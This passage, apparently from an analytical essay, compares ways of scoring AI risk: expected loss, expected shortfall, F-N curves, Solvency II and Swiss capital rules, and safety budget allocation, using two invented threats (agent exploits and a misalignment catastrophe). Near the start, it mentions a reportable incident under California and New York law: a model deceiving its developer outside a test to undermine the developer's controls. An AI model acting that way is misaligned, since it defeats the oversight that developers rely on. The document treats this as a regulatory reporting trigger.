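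This is a sensible way to decide which risks a company must assess, because the company and the regulator don't have to agree on a probability first. It would be a poor way to rank threats, since it treats a $2 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss alike. California and New York also require reports of some events that do no damage. One example is a model deceiving its developer outside a test to undermine the developer's controls, if this shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. California allows 15 days for such a report, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours.

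The laws let developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' limits usually depend on what a model can do, not on the likelihood and severity of harm. Many developers also consider only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes every model already released, total risk can grow without any developer breaching its limits. Ten models that each added 0.05 percentage points to Threat B's probability would double it from 0.5% to 1%. Preventing this requires a limit on total risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with tolerances set in advance.

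### Limits on how often accidents happen

Other industries set limits using probabilities. US aviation rules, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* cites as a precedent, allow fewer than one failure that prevents a safe landing per billion flight hours. But this limit applies to the frequency of one class of accident, not to probability times severity.

Regulators of chemical plants and similar sites often use F-N curves, which show how frequently accidents kill *N* or more people. An F-N curve is a table of exceedance probabilities drawn as a graph. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

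Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls an industrial site's risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming a slope of 1, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely. The Dutch line has a slope of 2, according to the course text *Flood risk evaluation*, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times less likely.

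| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Under this kind of limit, a low average loss cannot offset a severe accident. But the result depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. If the slope is 1, a threat's score is the largest product of a loss and the chance of losing at least that much. Threat A's products are 1 × 50, 0.10 × 200 and 0.01 × 1,000, so it scores 50. Threat B ties with it, because 0.005 × 10,000 is also 50. They would still tie if Threat A's larger losses rose from 200 to 500 and from 1,000 to 5,000, although its expected loss would almost double from 73 to 140. With a slope of 2, the loss is squared before it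 is multiplied by the chance, and Threat B ranks far higher, with a score of 500,000 against Threat A's 10,000.

The same thing happens with deaths. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares two systems that only just meet the same limit. One has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year and the other 0.075.

Evans and Verlander's more serious objection is that F-N lines can lead to inconsistent judgments. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates this with a limit of 1/*n* accidents a year with *n* or more deaths. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and another has 0.01 a year with 100 deaths each, so both are exactly at the limit. If a regulator assesses them as one system and doubles the limit to 2/*n*, the combined system reaches only 55% of the new limit, though neither system has changed.

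By the same arithmetic, two systems that each exceeded the limit by 50% would together reach about 83% of the combined limit and pass. This matters less for chemical plants, because the boundaries between plants are clear. An "AI system" could mean a model, each of its copies or every product built on it, so a company could choose the grouping that passes.

Expected deaths avoid the problem because they can be added together. HSE's withdrawn guidance told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths because research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents.

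### Capital to keep an insurer solvent

Insurers hold capital so that they can still pay claims after a very bad year. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, requires enough to cover the VaR at 99.5% over one year. The Swiss Solvency Test uses ES at 99%, which Milliman's *How equivalent are the quantitative aspects of Swiss Solvency Test* lists as tail value at risk. The two rules nearly agree for losses that follow a bell curve, at 2.58 and 2.67 standard deviations above the average, but not for the invented threats.

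| | Threat A | Threat B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II (VaR at 99.5%) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Swiss Solvency Test (ES at 99%) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,537 |

These figures include expected losses, which an insurer should cover from premiums. Solvency II requires capital only for unexpected losses, according to French Business Law's translation of the French rules.

The Swiss rule does not fully cover Threat B, because 5,000 would pay for only half of a catastrophe. Even 10,000 might not help, since a catastrophe that large would probably destroy much of the value of the shares and bonds in which the insurer keeps its capital, and it might leave few customers to compensate. Capital rules are designed for situations where an insurer may fail but courts, markets and other insurers carry on.

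An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an insurer with assets of 1,000 covered both threats in full. It could pay for Threat A even in the worst year, but it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the loss from Threat B, leaving the other 9,000 to fall on everyone else. For the insurer's owners, Threat B is a 1-in-200 chance of losing 1,000, so its ES at 99% falls from 5,000 to 500, half of Threat A's 1,000. An insurer can therefore use ES correctly and rank agent exploits first, while a government using ES at the same level would rank misalignment first.

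### How insurers treat AI losses in 2026

Insurers already cover many losses from AI agents without having decided to. Trout and colleagues report that most of this risk falls under older cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI, so insurers have not charged for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

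Some insurers are adding exclusions. Rooprai and Saini found that others, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, are reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI system that breaks into a network on its own counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specific cover for problems such as models that perform badly or invent facts. The cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, less than a third of Threat A's hypothetical loss in an ordinary year.

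*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to strengthen the AI insurance market. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if they shared data and standards, but advise them to exclude losses that would hit many customers at once, such as those from a failure at a major model provider. For loss of control and other catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

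Insurers' response can add to the loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a lack of terrorism insurance stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. A government ranking threats should count this wider damage, even though an insurer has no reason to hold capital against it.

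### Dividing a safety budget

A team with a safety budget has to rank actions, and the worst threat is not always the best one to spend on. Suppose the same sum could either cut Threat A's losses by 10% or cut Threat B's probability from 0.5% to 0.495%, a relative reduction of 1%. The table shows how much each option would lower the score of the threat it targets.

| Measure | Cut A's losses by 10% | Cut B's probability by 1% | Cut in B's probability needed to draw level |
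|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 7.3 | 0.5 | 14.6% |
| ES at 95% | 36 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Square-root distortion | 17.7 | 3.5 | 5.0% |
| Squared disutility | 3,012 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| Largest possible loss | 100 | 0 | Only complete elimination helps |

Threat B ranks first by a wide margin under ES, but spending on Threat A is better under both ES and expected loss. These two measures disagree about spending only if the money could cut Threat B's probability by between 3.6% and 14.6%. The choice of measure still matters, because spending on Threat B is better under squared disutility even for a 1% cut.

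A measure that gives catastrophe more weight doesn't always give more credit for making it less likely. Under the square-root measure, Threat B scores four times as high as Threat A, compared with 2.8 times under ES. But the square-root measure requires a larger cut in Threat B's probability, because a 1% cut lowers the score by only about 0.5%. Ranking by the largest possible loss puts Threat B first and gives no credit for making it less likely.

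The effect of the spending is the hardest number to estimate. A company can compare its losses from agent exploits before and after it installs a new defence, but nobody can observe a 1% fall in the probability of a misalignment catastrophe. Even so, it may be easier to judge whether a research programme would reduce the danger by at least 3.6% than to estimate its exact effect. If experts think a 10% reduction is plausible, a team using ES should fund the programme, while a team using expected loss should still spend the money on exploits.

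### Scoring the threats together

An organisation exposed to both threats may care most about the years with the highest total losses. If the threats are independent, their combined ES at 95% is 1,346.5. An analyst can divide this between them by averaging each threat's losses over the 5% of years with the highest total losses. About 1,000 comes from Threat B and 347 from Threat A. Threat A's share is slightly below its separate score of 360 because losses from exploits are usually ordinary in the years when the catastrophe happens.

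Shares calculated this way always add up to the total, so they are useful for charging each team for the risk it creates. They are less useful for choosing what to do. Threat B's share is almost three times Threat A's, but cutting A's losses by 10% would lower the combined ES by 34.7, while cutting B's probability by 1% would lower it by only 9.9.

At 95%, these savings are close to the ones calculated separately, but at 99.5% they are very different. Teams that score their own threats separately would find that the two options tie, because each lowers its own threat's ES by 100. When the threats are scored together, the cut to Threat A's losses lowers total ES by 7.3 and the cut to Threat B's probability lowers it by 90.7. This is because the worst 0.5% of years for the total are the years with a catastrophe, and reducing the losses from exploits makes little difference to those years.

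### Catastrophes that compete for the same money

The cost of preventing one threat can also affect whether preventing another is worthwhile. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) considered a society that faces several possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism, pandemics and climate change. They found that averting all of them may not be worth the cost, even if averting each one alone would be. In an earlier version, they warned that judging catastrophes in isolation can lead to policies that are far from optimal.

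An invented example shows how this can happen. A society has an income of 100, and its disutility is 100 divided by the amount it has left to spend. Each of two independent catastrophes has a 50% chance of halving that amount, and averting either one costs 30.

| Policy | Spending before any catastrophe | Expected disutility |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100 | 2.25 |
| Avert one | 70 | 2.14 |
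| Avert both | 40 | 2.50 |

Averting either catastrophe alone is worthwhile, but averting both is worse than doing nothing. Spending the second 30 hurts more than spending the first because the society has less left. Separate cost-benefit analyses would approve both projects.

The effect almost disappears when prevention is cheap. If averting each catastrophe cost 1 instead of 30, the society should avert both. Most spending on AI safety is small compared with the world's income, so the effect is not a good reason to reject a research programme. It matters more for a long halt to AI development, which could cost far more and leave less money for preventing pandemics or wars.

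### Whether one measure could serve every decision

The best argument for a single measure is that mixing measures wastes money. Suppose two agencies each face their own copies of Threats A and B, and each can cut either A's losses by 10% or B's probability by 5%. The agency that uses expected loss chooses to cut A's losses, which lowers expected loss by 7.3 instead of 2.5. The agency that uses ES at 95% chooses to cut B's probability, which lowers ES by 50 instead of 36. Whichever measure is right, one agency has made the wrong choice, and the government would do better if both used the right one.

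This is a good reason for agencies that make the same kind of decision to use the same measure, but not a reason for the measure that divides budgets to also determine safety limits or insurers' capital. HSE combines several rules in one framework. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below those limits, it mainly compares the cost of extra safety with the benefit, and in all cases it expects good practice. HSE argues that limits alone can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, while comparing costs and benefits alone puts no upper bound on risk.

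A defender of expected disutility can accept most of this. A simple limit may prevent more harm than a case-by-case calculation if companies would otherwise underestimate their risks, and a capital rule only has to protect an insurer's customers. So different decisions can have different rules even if they all use one scale for how bad outcomes are.

A common scale also helps expose rules that imply strange values. Høj values a death at 7 million Swiss francs and calculates that an F-N line with a slope of 2 treats an accident with 100 deaths as causing 69 billion francs of harm beyond the deaths. Høj recommends estimating such indirect harm explicitly instead of choosing a steeper line.

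The same check applies to AI thresholds. If SB 53's 50 casualties and $1 billion were equally bad, each death or serious injury would count as $20 million. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts implies $100,000 a death. An agency that used both pairs of thresholds to divide a budget would value some lives 200 times as much as others, though neither pair was meant as an exchange rate between lives and money.
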